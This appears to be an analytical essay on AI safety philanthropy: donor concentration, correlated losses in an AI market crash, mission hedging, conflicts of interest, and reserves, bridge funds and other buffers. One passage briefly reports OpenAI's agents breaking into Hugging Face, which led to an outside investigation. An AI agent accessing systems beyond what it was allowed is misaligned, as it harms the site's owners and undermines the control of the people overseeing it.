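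These figures cover all causes, and AI safety may get only a small part of the money. Charities working on global health, poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. At least one Anthropic founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings scheme for children. Anthropic's example of what its own fund could support is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company will keep its safety research in-house because, it says, the research has commercial value as well as public benefit.

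If AI safety received 5% of $37 billion, it would gain $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling its philanthropic income. At 1%, it would gain $370 million, an increase of about a fifth. The field's prospects therefore depend much more on the donors' priorities than on whether the total is $37 billion or $40 billion.

### Thousands of donors in one market

Adding donors steadies a field's income only if their fortunes are fairly independent. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if most of them became donors, the field's concentration index would fall. But their wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares, so in a crash they would all lose money on the same day.

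The older donors' wealth is also partly tied to the AI market. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 the couple moved their stake to an unnamed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. If that nonprofit pays for AI safety grants, those grants also depend on Anthropic's share price. The rest of Moskovitz's fortune comes largely from Facebook, whose owner, Meta, is now an AI company too.

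A donor could hold shares in several AI companies instead of one, but the companies' finances are closely connected. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company struggles, the chipmaker loses a customer and part of its investment. Borrowing adds to these connections. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount.

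The Bank judged the British financial system resilient and did not predict a crash. It had seen repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, but little spillover between markets so far. It warned, however, that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. That part of the warning matters most for donors, because fortunes that usually look fairly independent could fall together in a bad year.

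If the AI market crashed, funding from outside philanthropy would probably fall along with the philanthropists' money. AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research and chipmakers donate computing time, and both would be looking for savings. By the covariance test, the new donors would therefore amplify the boom-and-bust cycle.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The argument is stronger for future grants than for this one, since a crash in AI valuations doesn't cancel money a funder has already paid.

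### A 50% fall in AI shares

To estimate how much funding the field would lose in a crash, suppose AI safety gets the extra $1.85 billion a year and existing funders keep giving about what Manifund expects for 2026. Suppose also that AI shares make up 40% of existing funders' wealth and all of the new donors' wealth. Nobody has published the real proportions. AI shares then fall by half, other assets hold their value, and every donor keeps giving the same percentage of its wealth.

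| Source of grants | Before ($ million a year) | Share of wealth in AI | After ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing funders except the OpenAI Foundation | 1,500 | 40% | 1,200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 100% | 125 |
| New donors from AI companies | 1,850 | 100% | 925 |
| Total | 3,600 | 75% | 2,250 |

The field loses $1.35 billion a year, or 37.5% of its income. If the existing funders had no AI shares, it would still lose 29%.

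With $2.25 billion, the field would still be better off than AI safety was in 2026, so the new donors raise the minimum level of funding but also make funding more volatile. People whom organisations had hired on the basis of $3.6 billion could lose their jobs.

The donors could easily prevent such a fall. After a 50% drop, the founders' pledge would still be worth $56 billion, enough to fund the whole field at $3.6 billion a year for about 15 years. But after its assets halved in 2022, Open Philanthropy cut its grants for technical safety research by 31%, although it had enough capital to avoid this. If every donor in the example cut its grants in the same proportion to its losses, the field would lose about 23% of its funding instead of 37.5%. That estimate rests on one funder in one year, but it suggests that very rich donors cut back when their wealth falls, even when they don't have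 to.

A crash would also make safety research cheaper. Computing power would probably cost less, and machine learning engineers would have fewer offers from technology companies. The amount of research would therefore fall by less than the funding.

### The case for mission hedging

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017) gives a reason for all these donors to keep their AI shares, although an ordinary investor would tell them to sell and diversify. A foundation that cares about how much good its money does, and not only how much it has, may do more good by holding assets that rise in value when its cause needs more money. Roth Tran named this strategy *mission hedging*. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for instance, might hold extra tobacco shares, so that it has more to spend if smoking increases and loses money it no longer needs if smoking collapses.

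In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, and then some event changes both the returns on its investments and the scale of the problem it works on. The foundation spends what it has left on reducing the problem. Let *m* be the good that an extra dollar does, which depends on how things turn out, and let r be an asset's return. If the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j, the expected good it does changes in proportion to

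Cov(m, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[m] × E[rⱼ − rₖ].

The first term is the value of the hedge, which is positive when asset j does relatively well at times when money does the most good. The second is the usual reason to prefer an asset, a higher expected return. If both assets have the same expected return, the foundation should move at least some money into the better hedge.

This works only if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran describes two ways that can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as when an ad campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit and so helps more people when there are more smokers. AI safety could fit either description, since a method that makes each AI system somewhat safer is worth more when there are more systems and they are more powerful.

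#### An example with fast and slow progress

Suppose a donor has 100 to invest. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and money does three times as much good if progress is fast. Cash stays at 100 either way. AI shares will be worth 180 after fast progress and 20 after slow progress, so their average value is also 100.

If the good done is proportional to spending, the shares produce

0.5 × 3 × 180 + 0.5 × 1 × 20 = 280,

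while cash produces 200. The shares do 40% more good with the same average amount of money.

That overstates the value of the shares, because a donor funds the best projects first. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, the shares produce 22.4 and cash produces 20, an advantage of about 12%. If it grows with the logarithm of spending, as Open Philanthropy usually assumes, the shares are worth only 104 in cash. The donor would then do best by holding 62.5% in AI shares and the rest in cash, which leaves 150 after fast progress and 50 after slow progress.

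A mission hedger's giving varies a lot, so it may well count as an amplifier under the covariance test, but the variation is useful if giving rises and falls with the field's need for money.

#### When shares fall and the danger doesn't

The example assumes that the share price rises with the danger, but it might not. Competition could force AI companies to sell powerful models at almost no profit. Governments could take control of the leading companies, or lenders could stop paying for data centres after dangerous models already exist. Share prices could also soar on hopes that the technology doesn't fulfil.

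Suppose there is some chance of a mismatch, in which the shares end at 20 despite fast progress or at 180 despite slow progress. Their average value is still 100.

| The good done grows with | Cash that does as much good as the shares, if there is no mismatch | Chance of a mismatch above which cash is better |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 140 | 50% |
| Square root of spending | 125 | 26% |
| Logarithm of spending | 104 | 3.5% |

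In the last row, a 1-in-25 chance of a mismatch is enough to make holding only AI shares worse than holding cash. A donor who expects strongly diminishing returns shouldn't put everything in AI shares, though a smaller holding may still be a good idea.

Funders' wealth has already fallen once while AI was advancing. Open Philanthropy's losses came in 2022, and ChatGPT was released late that year. This is weak evidence about how AI shares would behave, because the losses were tied to Meta shares, and Meta was then mainly a social media and advertising company.

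Another weakness is that even a perfect hedge can deliver the money too late to be of much use. A rise in AI shares may pay for more safety research only after the dangerous systems have arrived, and research that takes five years has to begin before then.

#### Whose portfolio matters?

A donor also has to consider what other donors own, because returns diminish with the whole field's spending. The field as a whole does best with 62.5% of its donors' wealth in AI shares in the logarithmic case, and with 75% in the table of grants before and after the crash. If either figure is roughly right, the field already has more of this hedge than it needs, mostly because its new donors work at AI companies. Mission hedging is then a reason for Anthropic's founders to keep some of their shares and for Coefficient and Tallinn to own other assets.

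Roth Tran discusses several other drawbacks, including lost donations, managers' distaste for the investment, and the chance that buying shares helps the company do more harm. She finds this last risk small for most foundations. In one model she cites, a polluting firm invested in cleaner technology only when environmentally minded investors controlled at least 20% of the investment in it. That evidence concerns shares that investors buy from one another, whereas early investors in Anthropic, including Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the company money it could spend on building AI. Anyone who thinks Anthropic has made AI more dangerous can reasonably count that investment against them, whatever the shares now pay for.

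The legal scholars Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) argue in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* that universities should invest their endowments solely for risk and return, because selling objectionable shares is unlikely to help society and makes an endowment harder to manage. Their concern about complexity applies to mission hedging too. But the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) reports Roth Tran's view that hedging suits only foundations with a specific cause. AI safety donors have such a cause, but universities generally don't.

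### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Much AI safety work looks for flaws in the leading companies' models, and a donor who owns shares in those companies can lose money from the results. The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. If a grantee's findings lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion it planned to give to all causes. Even if the foundation never interferes, a research group that hopes to have its grant renewed may choose a subject less likely to embarrass OpenAI.

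Because the foundation has the power to appoint OpenAI's board, it can do more than any outside donor could if a grantee shows that a model is unsafe. That is a good reason for it to fund such research, but it gives the public little reason to rely on research that only the foundation has funded. The field needs some investigators who would lose nothing if OpenAI's board disliked their conclusions.

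Anthropic's fund would have a similar problem, since the company will own it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board. If the trustees chose the fund's grantees, or appointed the people who did, the conflict of interest would be smaller than if managers chose them.

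The fund also can't use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving. This addresses the worry that Anthropic might use charity to buy favourable laws, but organisations that lobby for AI regulation will need other donors. Those donors may be wary because, as Olson notes, the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Anthropic's founders and some of its staff.

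Gifts from individual employees raise less concern. Once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, Anthropic can't take them back, and the employee can recommend a grant to one of Anthropic's critics. Few people may want to annoy their employer this way, particularly if they still own its shares. But there are thousands of donors, including former employees, and a critic needs to persuade only a handful.

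Moskovitz and Tuna removed their own financial interest when they gave up their Anthropic stake. They may still want the nonprofit that holds it to have more to spend, so a weaker conflict of interest remains. Coefficient also funds Redwood, which investigated OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so a suspicious reader could ask whether Redwood had reason to be too harsh. OpenAI knew who funded Redwood, or could easily have found out, and chose it anyway.

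Refusing all AI-company money would leave the field more independent but much smaller, because few other rich donors are interested in it. It seems more sensible to accept the money for most research and reserve donations from people with no stake in AI for investigating particular companies. Such investigations cost little compared with the field's total budget. Redwood's $36 million grant was about 2% of what Manifund expects philanthropic funders to spend in 2026.

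### Can the field spend a windfall well?

Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". AI safety already has too few grantmakers. Based on Muehlhauser's estimate of how much a new grantmaker can direct in a year, distributing an extra $1.85 billion would require between 19 and 62 more.

Other causes can absorb money more easily. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households and can expand mainly by reaching more of them. Even so, it has spent months preparing for new donors, partly by arranging a larger supply of the cheap phones recipients need for payments. AI safety organizations can buy more computing power quickly, but they can't add experienced research leaders as quickly.

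The new donors might ease the shortage themselves. Many of them build AI systems and could recognise a good technical project without waiting for Coefficient's staff. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare research charity, expects midsize donors to play an outsize role in funding work for animals. He says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot, but he saw plenty of room for others and didn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

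Donors with technical knowledge will still make mistakes, and they may make the same ones if they work in the same offices and read the same proposals. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects this generation of donors to give more quickly than earlier ones. The FTX Future Fund also gave quickly, and many of its projects had no alternative funder when the money stopped.

Giving more slowly would lower the field's adjustment costs, but it works best if donors sell their shares first. A donor-advised fund makes it easy to wait because the donor has already received the tax deduction. But if a donor sets aside Anthropic shares for grants in 2031, neither the donor nor anyone hiring staff in expectation of those grants yet knows how much the grants will be worth.

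## Which funding arrangements soften a shock?

Cash that a grantee already holds helps against almost any shock, but usually for only a year or two. Having several funders helps when one of them leaves, but much less when they all lose money at once. A promise of future grants helps only if the funder still has the money to pay them.

### Reserves

A *reserve* is money an organisation saves in case its income falls. Suppose a research group receives and spends $250,000 a month, and 70% of its income comes from one funder. If that funder stops giving, the group still receives $75,000 a month from others and has to take the remaining $175,000 from its reserve.

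| Reserve, in months of normal spending | Main funder vanishes | Main funder vanishes and the group cuts spending by a fifth | All funders cut their grants by 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | lasts 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 12 | 17 months | 24 months | 32 months |

The last column uses the fall in income from the earlier example of an AI market crash. The reserve lasts longer in that case because the group loses less of its income, but the slump may last longer too. After 2008, large US foundations' domestic grants stayed below their 2007 level until 2014. A 37.5% cut that lasted as long would use up every reserve in the table.

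The usual target for an operating reserve is three to six months of expenses. Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* repeats a warning that reserves should solve "timing problems, not deficit problems". A group that loses 70% of its income has a deficit problem, so it should draw on its reserve only while it looks for new money or shrinks. *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* similarly concludes from financial data that six months of expenses is too little to replace lost income fully, but may be enough to cushion the fall while managers try something else. In *Surviving the Black Swan Event*, Irvin and Furneaux (2021) calculated separate targets for 25 kinds of nonprofit, because some have much more erratic income than others, and warned that three months could be far too little for certain kinds. The same probably applies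 to an AI safety group with one dominant funder.

Many nonprofits have reserves worth less than three months of expenses. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the share with at least that much doubled between 2018 and 2022, but only to 36%. In 2020, the Kendeda Fund, an American foundation, invited 37 of its grantees to build reserves. Twenty of them had none, and most of the others had less than three months' worth.

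One reason groups don't save larger reserves is that managers would rather spend money on their work now, which makes sense if the work is urgent. To save a 12-month reserve over four years, the group in the example would have to raise an extra $750,000 a year, a quarter of its budget, and leave it in the bank. Donors may also see a large balance as a sign that the group doesn't need them. A funder that wants its grantees to have reserves should therefore say so and pay for them.

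### Mixed income

In 2019, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) on whether nonprofits with more varied income are financially healthier. In Nonprofit Quarterly, they call the findings messy and conflicting. Varied income sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. The results differed partly because researchers had studied different kinds of nonprofits and measured different outcomes, such as growth and survival.

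Researchers who find that diversifying income harms organisations mostly point to the added costs. Each source takes staff time to win and report on, and some sources pull an organisation away from its purpose. New funding can also displace existing funding. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding* (2019) found that nonprofits receiving more from their main government funder tended to receive less from other government funders, especially if they were small. For emergency health and humanitarian groups, the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* followed 11,335 of these groups between 2003 and 2020 and found that more varied income weakened their finances.

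Whether diversifying income helps also depends on the type of shock. *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (Choi, 2025) uses nationwide US data from 2004 to 2012 to compare nonprofits' income before, during and after the Great Recession. Nonprofits that drew on a wider mix of government grants, donations, fees and investments had steadier income before the recession, but not during or after it. Governments, donors and customers all cut back in a recession, whereas one funder's departure gives the others no reason to leave.

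Choi concludes that a wider mix of income made it less steady in the worst two years, 2008 and 2009, but that seems too strong. Before the crisis, a one-point rise in the diversification index lowered volatility by 0.156 percentage points, and the figure for the crisis is an increase of 0.108. If the crisis figure is a change from the earlier effect, as the model's design suggests, diversification still reduced volatility, by about a third as much as before.

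Choosing funding sources that don't fall at the same time is more promising than dividing income evenly among whatever sources are available. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* tested this approach on data from 2008 to 2012 and found that it reduced both ordinary volatility and extreme losses. For an AI safety group, a government contract might be better protection than a second donor whose fortune is in AI shares, even if the donor offers more money and asks for fewer reports.

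### Longer grants

A funder can slow its cuts by making grants that last several years. Suppose a foundation pays out 90 a year through three-year grants, a third of which come up for renewal each year. If it halves its new awards, its payments fall to 75 in the first year, 60 in the second and 45 in the third. With one-year grants, they would fall to 45 immediately. For existing grantees, multi-year grants work much like a budget based on a rolling average of assets.

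But people without a grant get no such protection, because new awards halve at once. If the foundation needs its total payments to fall by a third in the first year, it has to stop making new awards, since the grants it has already promised will cost 60. Open Philanthropy did roughly this in November 2022, when it kept its existing commitments and paused most new ones. Multi-year grants therefore move much of a shock from established organisations to newcomers and to anyone whose renewal falls in a bad year. A funder could reduce this problem by reserving part of each year's budget for new applicants, but it would then have less to promise to existing grantees.

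A funder that leaves a field because its priorities have changed can soften the shock with a final grant, but a donor that has run out of money can't. A final grant costs the funder little compared with staying. In the example above, one more year's support ($2.1 million) would give the group 12 more months to find other money. MacArthur's last nuclear grants were more generous than that but still didn't solve the problem, because no new funder of similar size appeared.

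### Payment up front

A five-year grant paid in yearly instalments still depends on the donor being able and willing to pay in year five. If the donor pays everything on the first day, a later fall in its wealth or a change of mind can't reduce the grant. But the donor then can't withhold later instalments if the project goes badly, and it loses whatever the money would have earned in the meantime.

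The best evidence on what happens when such a gift runs out comes from MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares. Since 2020 she has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations, with no conditions on how or when they spend it. Beasley (2023), in *Some funders skeptical of MacKenzie Scott's philanthropic giving style*, reported other funders' fears that grantees would fall off a "financial cliff" once they had spent the money.

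The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which researches and advises foundations, studied Scott's grantees for three years. In the first year, 277 organisations replied, and Fortune (2022) reported that the widespread fear of other donors pulling back was largely unfounded. For the last report, *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 recipients and compared tax filings from about 1,000 recipients with those of similar nonprofits she had not funded. According to the Center, most recipients were using the gift to strengthen their long-term finances, and few expected a sharp drop in funding once it was spent.

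The size of the gifts helps to explain this. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. An organisation that saved all of it would have had about nine months of reserves. One that spent it evenly over three years would have raised its budget by about a quarter for those years, and would then have had to cut spending by about a fifth or find new money. That is a serious cut, but much smaller than the one caused by losing a funder that provides 70% of the budget.

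There are several reasons to treat the result cautiously. Scott's team chose organisations partly for their stable finances and experienced leaders, but the researchers matched the comparison group only on budget, field and mix of income, so recipients would probably have done better than the comparison group even without the gift. Only 43% of those invited to the last survey replied, and the researchers couldn't tell whether organisations in difficulty were less likely to reply. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the study with other donors' money.

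The largest gap in the evidence is the short follow-up. Organisations were surveyed one to four years after their gift, and only 512 had tax filings for the second year after it. Many had probably not finished spending the money. As Fortune (2025) wrote, the feared consequences had not appeared, "at least not yet". The study is good evidence that capable organisations don't waste a large sum paid at once, but weaker evidence about whether they face a funding cliff when the money runs out. It is of little use for judging what happens to AI safety groups that have hired staff in the expectation of renewal, because Scott's recipients had no reason to expect a second gift.

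### Setting the money aside first

A donor who can't pay for everything at once can still irrevocably transfer the money to an independent foundation before promising it to anyone. The foundation then owns enough to honour its grants even if the donor loses interest or goes bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund instead made promises that depended on a company continuing to pay.

A donor's transfer to a foundation isn't enough on its own if the foundation receives shares and keeps them. A foundation that owes $100 million over four years and holds $100 million in one company's stock can't keep all its promises if the stock falls 50%. It should sell enough shares to cover what it has promised, and can take risks with the rest. Donors can still use mission hedging by holding AI shares to pay for grants not yet promised.

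An irrevocable gift to a foundation does not always survive a fraud, because a bankruptcy estate could try to claw it back. Paying grants up front has the same weakness, as some FTX grantees found out.

### A shared bridge fund

If only a few groups lose a funder each year, a shared reserve can protect them with less money than separate reserves. Suppose there are 20 groups like the one in the example, each with a 10% chance of losing its main funder in a given year. Each group would need $2.1 million to replace that funder for a year, so separate reserves would total $42 million. A shared fund of $10.5 million could cover any five groups. If the losses are independent, more than five groups would lose their main funder in only about one year in 90, so the shared fund would provide nearly the same protection for a quarter of the money.

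Now suppose that all 20 groups have the same main funder. If it stops giving, they all apply at once, and the $10.5 million lasts three months. AI safety is closer to this second case because Coefficient Giving is its dominant funder. A bridge fund of this size would help when a funder drops a small area of work, as Good Ventures did in 2024, but would do little if Coefficient itself were in trouble.

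The source of the bridge fund's own money would also matter. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly, has raised about $30 million over three years. If a fund like that relies on new donations each year, it may run short in the year when the most people need it.

### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

Funders can also share the work of choosing grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-process*, several recommenders each estimate how much good the first dollars to each applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. They discuss and revise their estimates. Software then divides the budget in small steps. It gives each recommender's next dollar to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, taking into account what the others have already given. The donors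 decide how much influence each recommender has.

This makes it easier to respond to a shock, because the recommenders have in effect already said what they would cut first. If the budget halves, the same answers produce a new list of grants without another round of meetings. Donors can also join or leave without anyone having to start again. If Moskovitz had withdrawn from the main 2026 round, the round would have had 46% less money, but Tallinn's share could still have gone to the applicants the recommenders valued most.

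The S-process is less useful to a group that needs money soon. If the main round comes once a year and takes five months, a group that loses its funder just after the deadline could wait 17 months for a decision, longer than a 12-month reserve would last. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, uses the same method but plans four rounds a year. In its first round, recommendations were due two months after the deadline. On that schedule, the longest wait would be about five months, which a group with a six-month reserve could survive.

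Lightcone Commons expected to give only about $20 million in 2026. That would replace the main funder of nine groups like the one in the example, if it funded nothing else. Its initial donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it helps more by deciding quickly than by adding an independent source of money.

### Borrowing against pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, or IFFIm (2026), is a British charity that turns governments' long-term pledges into immediate cash for childhood vaccination. Eleven governments have made pledges, which according to Devex are legally binding and run for around 20 years. Since 2006, IFFIm has sold bonds to raise money for Gavi straight away, and it repays investors as the governments pay their yearly instalments.

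If a government pledges $100 million a year for 20 years and investors want 4% interest, the pledge is worth about $1.36 billion today. At 6% it is worth about $1.15 billion. The vaccine programme gets less than the $2 billion the government will eventually pay, but it can vaccinate children many years sooner. The benefit is greatest when early spending prevents harm that later spending couldn't undo.

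IFFIm sped up spending. Gavi credits it with nearly doubling Gavi's funding in its first five years, and O'Brien's *UK bond pushes global vaccine funding past $10bn* puts the total it has raised at over $10 billion. But its share of Gavi's funding has shrunk. Devex once put it at around a third of everything Gavi had received, and Gavi later put it at a sixth over 18 years. Money spent early isn't available later, and IFFIm can't keep borrowing unless governments keep pledging. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* (2026) reports that IFFIm planned to issue $1.5 billion of bonds in 2026 but needed new pledges.

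The scheme protects a programme against governments losing interest, since they remain legally bound to pay. It would be harder to copy with AI donors. Investors trust IFFIm because a group of governments has promised to repay them. A founder's pledge of shares is a much weaker guarantee, because the shares could lose half their value in a month. Lenders would probably lend only a fraction of that value and might demand repayment in a crash, just when the donor wanted to use the loan for grants.

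### What would have helped in November 2022?

A small, fast bridge fund would probably have given people the most help per dollar. About $2 million would have replaced all 119 of the Future Fund's smallest grants, across all causes. Speed mattered more than size; Kettnaker's college, for example, gave him less than three months to find new funding, and a bridge fund could have paid his fees while a larger funder considered his application.

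The bridge fund would have needed its own cash, because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had fallen together that year. It would also have needed a policy on clawbacks. It could have lent money to grantees who were afraid to spend their FTX grants, and asked for repayment only if the estate made no claim. This would have kept the work going without promising the estate anything.

Reserves covering six months of spending would have helped organisations, but students and people who had just left a job couldn't have built them up from grants they hadn't yet received. Having several funders would also have helped, but the Future Fund had deliberately looked for projects that other donors didn't know about.

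Setting money aside before promising it would also have limited the damage. If the Future Fund could have promised only cash that an independent foundation already held, it would have made fewer promises, and fewer people would have given up other plans. But because of the fraud, the FTX estate might still have claimed that cash.

### What would help in an AI market crash?

In the earlier example of a crash, the field lost $1.35 billion a year. A bridge fund of a few million dollars would make no visible difference to a loss that size, and a wider mix of donors whose wealth comes from AI wouldn't help much either. Multi-year grants would delay the cuts, but mostly by leaving less money for new applicants. The S-process could help donors quickly choose the least harmful cuts.

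The most effective protection would be for donors to sell some shares before the crash and keep the proceeds in cash or short-term government bonds. Covering the whole gap for two years would take $2.7 billion, about 2.4% of what the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth at the offer price, leaving nearly all of their shares available for mission hedging. However, the founders cannot sell until the lock-up ends, and a crash could come first.

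Someone would also have to stop the money from being spent during the boom. Nonprofit managers tend to favour current spending over saving, and a donor with a list of good projects will be tempted to do the same. An independent foundation could adopt a rule in advance, such as spending the money only when total grants to the field have fallen by 15% or more from the previous year. Funders publish their figures late, so the rule would work better if the largest ones agreed to report their payments every quarter. The money would be gone after two years. If AI shares had not recovered by then, organisations would still have to shrink, but they would have had time to do it without dismissing a third of their staff at once.
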